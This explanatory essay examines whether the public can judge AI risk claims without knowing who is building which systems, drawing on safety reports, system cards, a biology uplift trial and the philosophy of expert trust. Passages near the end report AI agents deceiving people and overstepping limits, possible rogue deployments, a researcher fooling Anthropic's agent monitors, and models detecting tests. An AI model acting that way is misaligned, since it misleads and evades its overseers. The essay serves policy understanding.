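# Whether the public can evaluate AI risk claims without knowing who is developing which systems

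## Who builds advanced AI and what the public is told

Companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems and decide much of what anyone else learns about them. Company leaders, their staff, academics, campaigners and governments make public statements about how dangerous the systems are or will soon be. Voters, journalists and legislators have to decide which statements to believe, often about a system they have never used and sometimes about one they have never heard of.

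A *risk claim* is a statement that an AI system, a kind of system or the industry's conduct could or could not cause serious harm. Reassuring claims need evidence as much as alarming ones do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made an alarming claim when he warned that an AI-driven "swarm" of hijacked computers could take over the internet in less than a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are...* The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, makes a reassuring one. It discusses scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and judges that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such a risk.

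### From training run to release

A *developer* is an organisation that trains an AI model, whether or not it releases the model. Bengio and colleagues describe the work in stages, starting with collecting and cleaning a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, an algorithm uses billions or trillions of these examples to adjust the strengths of the model's internal connections (its *weights*, or parameters) and reduce its errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct.

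*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A rough estimate is C = N × r × t, where N is the number of chips, r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and t is the training time in seconds. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The training compute is then about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a particular model.

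Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. This expense keeps the number of developers small. It also means that outside scientists who doubt a developer's claim about a model cannot train a second copy to check it, as they could repeat an experiment in a cheaper science.

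Once the model works, the developer combines it with other software, such as a chat window, content filters and tools for browsing the web, and puts it to use. *Internal deployment* is use of the model inside the organisation that built it, often before release or without any release. *External deployment* gives customers access through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Some developers also publish the trained parameters, creating an *open-weight model* that others can run and alter on their own machines.

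### The known developers

A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Lawmakers need a measurable standard, so they approximate this with a threshold for training compute, company revenue or both. An unreleased model can also be a frontier model, so any public list of frontier developers includes only those that have made some of their work public.

Three American companies head that list in late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model. Anthropic's closest counterpart is Claude Fable 5.2. In *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, Zvi put the two models level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and put Astra three points behind on a similar index from Artificial Analysis. Google has the Gemini 4 family,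 whose larger November model is Neon.

People outside these companies know the models mostly by using them, but companies can make claims about a model before outsiders can try it. When Google announced Argon, an earlier Gemini 4 model, at the end of September, Zvi wrote in *AI #188* that the benchmark figures looked competitive, but that it was far too early to judge because he had no access to the model.

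Two more American developers, SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, and Meta, which makes the Muse models, released new versions in July. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, placed both companies months behind the frontier.

China has more developers with large released models than Europe does. As of early 2026, Bengio and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, and they include ByteDance's Doubao-1.5 among AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision). Newer versions have since appeared. Zvi mentions GLM-5.3 in early October and lists Alibaba's Qwen4 Max among November's new models. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so outsiders can examine those models more closely than they can examine Astra or Fable. In *AI #197*, Zvi assumes that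 closed American models still have a large lead.

The European entries in the same list are Mistral 3.1, from the French company Mistral AI, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions. The list gives examples without ranking them, so it shows that these developers release models but not that they are at the frontier.

Some well-funded developers have released little to the public. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, but fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product and only slightly more than half had published any code. One of them, Thinking Machines Lab, raised $2 billion and has launched Tinker, a service for customising models.

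Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the extreme case of a developer that tells the public little about its work. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 to build a single product, a safe AI system that surpasses human intellectual ability across a broad range of tasks. Singh gives its total funding as $8 billion. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, in the Israeli business paper Globes, puts it at $7 billion and reports over 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. On 27 July 2026, SSI and the chip maker Nvidia announced a partnership that brought SSI $5 billion of this funding and access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA...* reports that even then SSI had not officially disclosed how far the project had got, how it was designing and training the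 system, or when the system would be ready.

In late August one of SSI's investors said that the company would release its first language model within about a week. SSI seems not to have released one by early December. On paper it has enough money for several systems at the cost Bengio and colleagues give, but money is weak evidence of capability. Nobody outside the company can tell whether SSI is ahead of the companies above, far behind them, or working on something the usual tests would not measure.

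### Four things to know about a system

SSI shows that knowledge of a developer and knowledge of its work are separate matters. It helps to split what the public may or may not know into four:

- who is building a system;
- which system it is, meaning the particular model and version;
- what it can do;
- how people use it, inside the developer as well as outside.

*Visibility* is how much a given audience knows about who is building which system and what it can do, and it varies between audiences. The Center for AI Safety reported that in the summer of 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while assessments of its capabilities continued. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model before its public release. Testing or review by a body other than the developer is called a *third-party evaluation*. For a time, both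 governments had information about GPT-5.6 that the public lacked.

Two of OpenAI's models show that the four do not always occur together. GPT-6.2 Astra is on sale, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes who can buy it. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to come out first, but OpenAI held it back in late September, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The released model also has a system card, the document in which a developer sets out its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, internal deployment, dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes and discusses its main findings. A system card is one form of *disclosure*, which is information that a developer gives out about its systems or conduct, either to the public or confidentially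 to an authority.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra (released) | GPT-6.1 Astra (unreleased) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is building it | OpenAI, by its own announcement | OpenAI, by its own statement |
| Which system | A named version with a release date and a system card | A name, and a place in the series before 6.2 |
| What it can do | OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, and High both for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement (Zvi); customers can try it for themselves | OpenAI found it not good enough at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg); the public cannot try it |
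| How people use it | Through ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API (Rojas); also inside OpenAI | The statement that Bloomberg quotes does not cover this |

Even for the released model, most of the third row is OpenAI's own assessment. The company set the thresholds, chose most of the tests and awarded the grades. The benchmark result in Rojas's article is also OpenAI's own. In it, the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Release lets other people try a model and disagree with the company. Zvi tried the released model, thought it more intelligent but in many ways less useful than what came before, and kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. Customers cannot try GPT-6.1 Astra, so the public has to trust OpenAI's one sentence about its faults.

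In the system card passages that Zvi quotes, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first *externally released* model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Readers can't tell from this wording alone whether an earlier model had already met the threshold inside the company.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a fairly visible unreleased model, because OpenAI had meant to sell it and then had to explain why it would not. The public knows less about other systems. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 an experimental, unreleased OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, but the public learned little else about it. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, having cut off their internet access, but the article doesn't name them. Tom's Hardware, relaying a report by the news site Axios, describes staff at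 OpenAI and Anthropic who are worried about unreleased models, without identifying the models.

The public is sometimes told what a system can do but not who built it. Globes quotes a University of Toronto researcher who said he had tried a remarkable model from an anonymous company. His account is close to worthless as evidence because nobody else can find the system and check. Crediting a result to a brand creates a milder version of the problem. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that "Claude" and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Claude is the name of a family of Anthropic models, so the credit alone does not identify which model was used.

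Release does not guarantee the other three kinds of knowledge either. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the results of its safety tests, and that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. During those weeks, anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, but people outside Google could not tell whether the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities.

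### Knowledge of internally deployed systems

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues conclude that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models. They treat this as a gap in the evidence on AI generally, and one that is particularly marked for systems that companies deploy internally and that outsiders neither use nor understand. They cite Apertus as one of the exceptions, developed with a high degree of openness, but also point to a series of studies that found limited and inconsistent transparency about training data, evaluations and safety.

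Bengio and colleagues accept that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, and that withholding details can make a model more secure. They also note that secrecy can hide bad practice, such as training on data the developer had no licence to use. Outsiders cannot tell from the secrecy alone whether a company's reasons are good or bad.

Their review covers evidence published before December 2025, and disclosure has changed since. OpenAI's system cards from the autumn of 2026 have a short section on internal deployment, the subject on which the review found outside knowledge weakest. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which is more than seventy pages long, the section takes up less than a page (p. 7). Zvi summarised the equivalent section for GPT-6.2 in a couple of sentences, reporting that OpenAI had been using the models internally under controls similar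 to those on outside use.

Bengio and colleagues also state that leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than the ones available to the public. This makes their reassuring claim about loss of control ambiguous, because "current systems" could mean only the systems that outside researchers had been able to study, or it could include the stronger ones that the companies were running privately when the review came out. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the review's industry reviewers, so people with private knowledge had an opportunity to object to the claim. A reader cannot tell whether they would have felt free to do so if the objection rested on an unannounced model.

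## The argument that risk claims cannot be judged without knowing who is building what

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argues that the public and government leaders could see too little to decide whether warnings of AI catastrophe were justified or were Silicon Valley hype. Policymakers knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose. Only the companies knew what they were building and which safety tests they were running, and the paper says that "even they can only guess" what their competitors had. The public could not find out who was building still more powerful models or who would get to use them. Hadfield and colleagues wanted governments to set up registries in response.

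They stop short of claiming that outsiders can't judge any risk claim at all. But it is tempting to draw that stronger conclusion from what they wrote, and the reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. To judge a risk claim is to form a justified view of whether it is true.
2. Whether a risk claim is true depends on facts about particular systems.
3. Only people who know who is building what have those facts.
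4. The public does not know who is building what.

So the public cannot judge risk claims.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because people often have justified views about things they have never examined. A doctor, for example, can diagnose measles from a rash without seeing the virus. The argument also needs the premise that the public has no good indirect evidence, such as testimony it has reason to trust from people who have tested the systems. Even if we grant that premise, the original four still need checking, and the second and third are true of only some risk claims.

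### What counts as judging a claim

The first premise is close to a definition, and it is a fair one as long as "justified" doesn't mean "certain". A justified view can be a probability, so someone who has good reasons to give a claim a one in five chance of being true has judged it.

Governments have to act on such views anyway. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A voter who won't form a view until there is proof is in practice choosing to wait.

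Even developers, who know who built their systems and have full access to them, judge risks without certainty. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because, after their own testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If judging a risk claim required more certainty than that, the developers could not have judged it either.

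People can also judge how well a speaker has supported a claim. If a company calls its model harmless without describing any tests, a reader can fairly say that the company has given no reason to believe it. That judgment is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the model is harmless, since unsupported claims are sometimes true.

### Four kinds of risk claim

The second premise treats all risk claims as if they depended on particular systems in the same way. They don't. At least four kinds come up in public debate:

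- claims about a kind of system ("models like these can help a novice");
- claims about a named system ("this model stays within its authorisation");
- claims about the whole field ("nobody has yet built X");
- claims about what would follow from a policy ("if we slow down, others overtake us").

### A kind of system: the biology trial

The claim that AI models can help a beginner do dangerous biology is about a kind of system, and outsiders have tested it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for which Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to both large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) and the internet, and the other 76 had the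 internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

On the main outcome, four of the 77 participants with LLMs completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. It came closest to a clear advantage in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without LLMs.

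Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that LLM access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So LLM access may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, but a fivefold increase looks very unlikely.

The trial was weaker than its size suggests because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a real benefit.

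Even so, the result changed informed opinion. Biologists and forecasters with strong track records had predicted completion rates of 12% without LLMs and 27% with them. One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), says the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* adds that the range of forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. They saw both at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the narrowing.

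The second premise is correct that the answer depended on facts about particular systems, but a sample of systems was enough to judge the claim without a list of the world's AI developers. The claim was about models of a certain kind, and the public models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were a reasonable sample of that kind.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of three funders of Active Site's study, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies helped with the design. The funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests, which probably required the developers' cooperation. A developer that refused to cooperate could have made the trial less informative, even if anyone could buy access to its models.

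The result also depends on when the trial ran. The METR article counts four frontier models that launched during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, but no later models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that needed no manual skill, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial with newer models could therefore find a larger effect. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. The trial provides hardly any evidence about a model that a company has built but not released, because nobody outside the company can tell how closely it resembles the models tested.

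The wording of the claim matters as much as the choice of models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer and found that those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two studies don't contradict each other, because answering questions on a screen and keeping cells alive are different skills. Neither study covers AI helping a team of experts to design something new, which is likely to be much harder to test, according to the METR article. Anyone told that "AI can help a novice" should ask what it helps the novice to do, and can ask this without knowing who is building what.

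### A named system

A claim about a named system depends only on facts about that system. A person who wants to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its authorisation needs access to that version, or a test by someone who has had access. The answer doesn't depend on what Google or a secretive start-up is doing.

If the model is on sale, the main obstacles to testing it are time and money. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so rigorous results for one model tend to arrive after its successor is released. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a clean test result is now weaker evidence of how a model behaves with customers.

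The second and third premises both hold if the company has not released the model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. However, the missing knowledge is narrower than "who is building what".

### The whole field

One public demonstration proves that some AI system can do something, but proving that no system can do it requires a complete list of systems and a correct result for each.

The asymmetry holds for both alarming and reassuring claims. Checking the reassuring claim "Nobody has built a model that could design a new pathogen" requires the complete list, and so does checking the alarming claim "No developer can control its most capable model." But many reassuring claims have the "nobody has yet" form, so secrecy tends to undermine those more.

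The July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how judging all AI models by the public ones can lead to a wrong conclusion. MathArena, a platform that tests models on newly set problems, gave the contest's problems to several leading public models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 out of 42 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal, The Decoder reported. A reader of those scores could reasonably have concluded that no AI system was yet near medal standard.

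That conclusion was already false. The unreleased OpenAI model from the first section had solved five of the six problems under the same rules as the human contestants, according to a company researcher quoted by Willison. Gizmodo pointed out that Google also had a gold-level result from an unreleased model. The research institute Epoch AI noted that the experimental models solved a problem that no public model had solved on MathArena, although it was the easiest on the exam for humans.

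MathArena's tests were sound, and no amount of testing on public models would have revealed the error. Outsiders learned of the error because the companies were proud of their result and announced it. A company that had trained a model with a dangerous skill would have less reason to announce it.

The missing part of the list can be put into numbers. Suppose that every known developer truthfully reports that it has not crossed some danger threshold. Beyond them are *n* hidden developers, from which the public has no report, and each has an independent chance *p* of having crossed. The chance that none of them has crossed is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

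P(somebody has crossed) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5% and three hidden developers, the chance that at least one has crossed is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With ten hidden developers, it is about 40%.

| Chance for each hidden developer | Three hidden developers | Ten hidden developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% |

The inputs are invented, and the public has no good way to measure them. Frontier training costs so much that ten unknown organisations doing it seem unlikely. But the hidden developers here also include known ones that report nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, the well-funded company described in the first section. A person who thought three and ten hidden developers equally likely should average the two results, which gives about 27%.

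Assuming independence probably makes the figures too high. Developers read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire one another's staff, so if one fails to cross a threshold, the others are more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, where either all developers have crossed or none has, the chance that at least one has crossed stays at 5% however many there are.

The absence of announcements or leaks is also some evidence that no hidden developer has crossed the threshold. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants mentioned leaks, commercial pressure and a culture of boasting as reasons advances become public. Suppose a hidden developer that had crossed the threshold would, with 50% probability, have announced or leaked it by now. If nothing has come out, the chance that any one developer has crossed it falls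 from 5% to about 2.6%, and the chance for at least one of ten developers falls from 40% to 23%. The Olympiad models fit this pattern, though a gold medal is an achievement companies want to boast about.

The assumption about known developers, by contrast, understates the chance. A truthful report can still be wrong if the tests missed something, in which case the chance is above zero even if there are no hidden developers.

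A claim that no AI system has reached a dangerous threshold is safer when the systems people can examine are far below it. Bengio and colleagues made such a claim in February 2026, when they judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control. They argued that this would take several advanced capabilities working together over long periods, whereas the agents they reviewed lost track of long tasks and often failed to adapt to obstacles. A hidden system would have had to be well ahead of every visible one to prove them wrong. But that margin shrinks as agents improve, and they also report that the length of task AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, an agent that can manage only an eighth of the required length would reach it in 21 months, and a private system with a head start would reach it sooner.

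### What would follow from a policy

Whether the prediction "If we slow down, others overtake us" is true depends on how far behind the nearest rival is, how fast it is moving and whether it would slow down too. A developer with a six-month lead can stop for three months and still be ahead of a rival that keeps its pace, but a developer with a two-month lead can't. The people making the claim often don't know which situation they are in, since according to Hadfield and colleagues even the companies are guessing about one another. Listeners therefore have good reason to discount a chief executive's confidence in the claim.

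Anyone who understands competition can assess part of the claim without access to hidden facts. Bengio and colleagues describe how a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. This supports the view that slowing down puts a company at a disadvantage, which is much weaker than the view that a rival would overtake it. Models of AI races are meant to connect the two views, but they also require figures for how close the rivals are.

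People can judge other policy claims without knowing anything about rivals. For example, a law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute will, by definition, not cover a dangerous model trained with less.

### Who has the facts

The third premise, that only people who know who is building what have the relevant facts, fails. In the biology trial, outsiders established facts about a kind of system. Developers also often lack facts about the systems they build. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a model. Hadfield and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that what the models can do depends partly on how they interact with the people and organisations that use them.

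Some of those facts emerge only once a system is in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Hospitals and patients may well have better evidence of such harms than the developer does.

The third premise is correct only in that people outside a company know little about its unreleased systems beyond what the company tells them. This matters because unreleased systems can be well ahead of public ones, as the Olympiad result shows.

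On the fourth premise, the public knows more than it did when Hadfield and colleagues wrote. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, and several jurisdictions have set up rules on transparency and incident reporting. Most people who follow the subject can name the main developers, but they cannot tell whether their list is complete or what those companies are running internally.

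The gap could widen again. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views* who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant described how a company might train a large model, keep it back and sell cheaper models derived from it. The sample is small and these are only expectations, but if they prove right, outsiders could learn less about the best models from the ones on sale. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report on the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of their internal models, which would make the fourth premise less true.

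### The objection from sound arguments

A critic might object that whether an argument is good or bad doesn't depend on who is building what. People judged arguments about nuclear war without knowing where the warheads were, the critic might add, so they shouldn't need a list of AI laboratories to judge an argument that advanced AI is dangerous.

Philosophers call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The critic is right about validity. Anyone can see, without knowing anything about any laboratory, that "we tested every model on sale and found nothing, so nobody has a dangerous model" is a bad inference.

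The critic is also right about soundness when the premises are general. One such premise is that training can give a system a goal its makers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. One experiment is enough to show that this can happen, regardless of what any company is training today.

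General arguments, however, usually reach only conditional conclusions. According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control would require a system that has sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. A reader can judge whether those three conditions would be enough without knowing whether any existing system meets them. If the system that meets them is private, an argument that such a system exists may be sound, but nobody outside the company could know that it is.

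So the objection holds for claims about what a kind of system could do and for policy claims that rest on how a rule or an incentive works. It fails for claims about an unreleased model, and for claims such as "nobody has yet" and "others will overtake us", because each relies on a premise about systems the listener cannot see.

| Kind of claim | Example | Knowledge needed to judge it | Does it take knowing who else is building? |
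|---|---|---|---|
| About a kind of system | "Models like these can help a novice" | Tests on a fair sample of such systems, and some idea of how newer ones differ | No, unless the claim extends to unreleased models |
| About a named system | "This model stays within its authorisation" | Access to that exact version, or a trustworthy test by someone who has had access | No |
| About the whole field | "Nobody has yet built X" | A complete list of developers, and correct results for all their systems, released or not | Yes to establish it; one public counterexample refutes it |
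| About a policy | "If we slow down, others overtake us" | How far behind the rivals are, how fast they are moving and how they would respond | Yes for predictions about rivals; no for claims that follow from how a rule works |

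## Relying on experts and evaluators who have seen the private evidence

A person who cannot examine an unreleased model may still be able to ask someone who has. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that we have good reasons to believe a claim if we have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. We don't need the other person's evidence, and may not even be able to understand it. If Hardwig is right, the public could judge claims about private systems as long as it can tell whom to trust.

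His main example is a particle physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number. If knowing something required having all the evidence for it, nobody would know the experiment's result, including the people who ran it.

Hardwig thinks the chain of trust has to end with a person who has the evidence. Laypeople who can't find out who the experts are have nobody to defer to. When the best experts disagree, laypeople should suspend judgment where they can. They can also reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that bias matters less among experts, because they can test a biased colleague's argument for themselves. Outside scientists can't test an unreleased model, so this safeguard is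 mostly missing for such a model.

### Choosing between a developer and its critic

Hardwig leaves open how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that could help:

- the arguments each expert gives;
- agreement from other experts;
- other experts' appraisals of them, including credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

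Take OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and suppose that a security researcher outside the company calls the rating marketing.

Few laypeople can follow the technical arguments, but Goldman thinks they can sometimes notice that one side keeps answering the other's points while its own go unanswered. He treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though a fallible one, since a polished debater can fake it. It is a poor sign here because OpenAI holds the test results and can answer most technical objections whether or not it is right. A critic who hasn't seen those results can't reliably judge the model's abilities, but anyone can assess whether a company gains from a frightening rating.

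Agreement from other experts helps only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim, and X and Y two experts who both endorse it. Then

odds after hearing both = odds before × P(X endorses | H) / P(X endorses | not H) × P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)

If Y would follow X just as readily when H is false, the last fraction equals 1 and Y's support adds no evidence. For illustration, suppose a listener starts at 20%, and X is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. X's endorsement raises the listener's probability to about 43%. If a second, equally reliable expert who ran separate tests also endorses the claim, it rises to 69%. If instead the second endorsement comes from ten commentators who have only read X's announcement, it stays at 43%.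 OpenAI employees who all rely on the same internal tests are more like the commentators than the second expert, as are critics who repeat one another.

Credentials do little to distinguish the two sides. The critic and OpenAI's head of testing might have the same doctorate, and a doctorate is no evidence that its holder has seen the model.

Interests are easier for a layperson to check. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Readers have similar reason to give less weight to a developer's reassurance about its own model. A developer's warning is harder to interpret, because it may impress customers and investors but may also bring regulators and expensive safeguards. A critic may have interests too, such as a job with a rival or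 a following that enjoys hearing that AI is hype.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. A layperson can't calculate when the next solar eclipse will be, but can check on the day whether the astronomer was right. AI experts have track records too, though not always good ones. Before the biology trial, for example, biologists and forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with language models would finish. That is a reason to distrust confident forecasts about novices in laboratories, but it is little reason to distrust experts who report what a model did in a test they ran themselves. Warnings are also harder to check against events. If OpenAI restricts its model because of the rating and no attack follows, those who believed the warning and those who doubted it can both claim they were right.

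A layperson who works through all five may therefore still not know whether to believe OpenAI or the critic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, questions whether novices can reliably choose between rival experts at all. That doubt looks justified when a developer disagrees with a critic who has no access to the private evidence. Laypeople would do better to look for a third party who has seen the evidence and has less at stake.

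### When the developer or the system has no name

The five sources are even weaker when the speaker won't say which system the claim is about. This was true of the University of Toronto researcher who praised an anonymous company's model, and of the OpenAI and Anthropic employees who were alarmed by unreleased models, although in the employees' case the public at least knew the companies.

Withholding a system's name most weakens track record as a way to judge an expert's claims about it. A named speaker may have a good record from earlier claims, but nobody can ever add the new claim to it because nobody will know which system to check, so the speaker risks little by exaggerating. Agreement between experts is also unreliable evidence. If three people each praise an unnamed model, a listener can't tell whether they tried three models or one, or whether two of them are repeating what the third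 told them.

To check a researcher for conflicts of interest, listeners need to know which company a claim is about, but not which model. Without the company's name, they can't check whether the researcher works for it or owns shares in it.

When the evidence is private, the public can still check a named speaker's credentials and the general parts of the argument, but it has only the speaker's word that a dangerous model exists.

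### What METR saw inside four companies

The non-profit evaluator METR published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies were using them.

METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It reached three conclusions:

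- The agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal one.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.
- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

METR's evidence on what the agents could do included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. To learn what agents tend to do, METR collected incidents from public documents and the companies' private reports. It found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

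One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR said the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's written reasoning. The publication of the monitors' weaknesses is some evidence that METR does not simply repeat what companies want to hear.

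In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR described a plan to assess each company as a whole rather than one model at a time. That makes sense for this risk, because whether a model is safe can depend on how closely the company watches it.

Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the project, describes a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages that summarises the findings across all four companies. The public therefore gets an assessment of the group, while only METR and the company concerned see the most detailed findings about each company. METR doesn't say in its progress report whether the companies could cut passages from the public version.

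The verdict is also limited to four companies in February and March 2026. It gives the public good grounds for a view about those companies at that time, but none for the claim that no developer anywhere had lost control of its agents.

### Government testing

Governments test models before release too, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026.

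A count of assessments shows how active officials have been, but not what they found. If an agency tests a model and tells only the developer and other officials, Hardwig's formula holds for those officials, and they may act sensibly on the results. The public learns only that the agency tested the model. It can infer only a little more if the model then goes on sale, because an agency that can only advise may have objected without being able to stop the release.

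A government agency has an advantage over a private evaluator because it doesn't need the developer's money. But a government that wants its AI industry to stay ahead may be slow to publish a bad result, and it may have sound security reasons for keeping details of a cyber or biology test secret. Laypeople should give a published government verdict more weight if it names the model and describes the tests, as they should with any evaluator's.

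### Evaluators who work inside the companies

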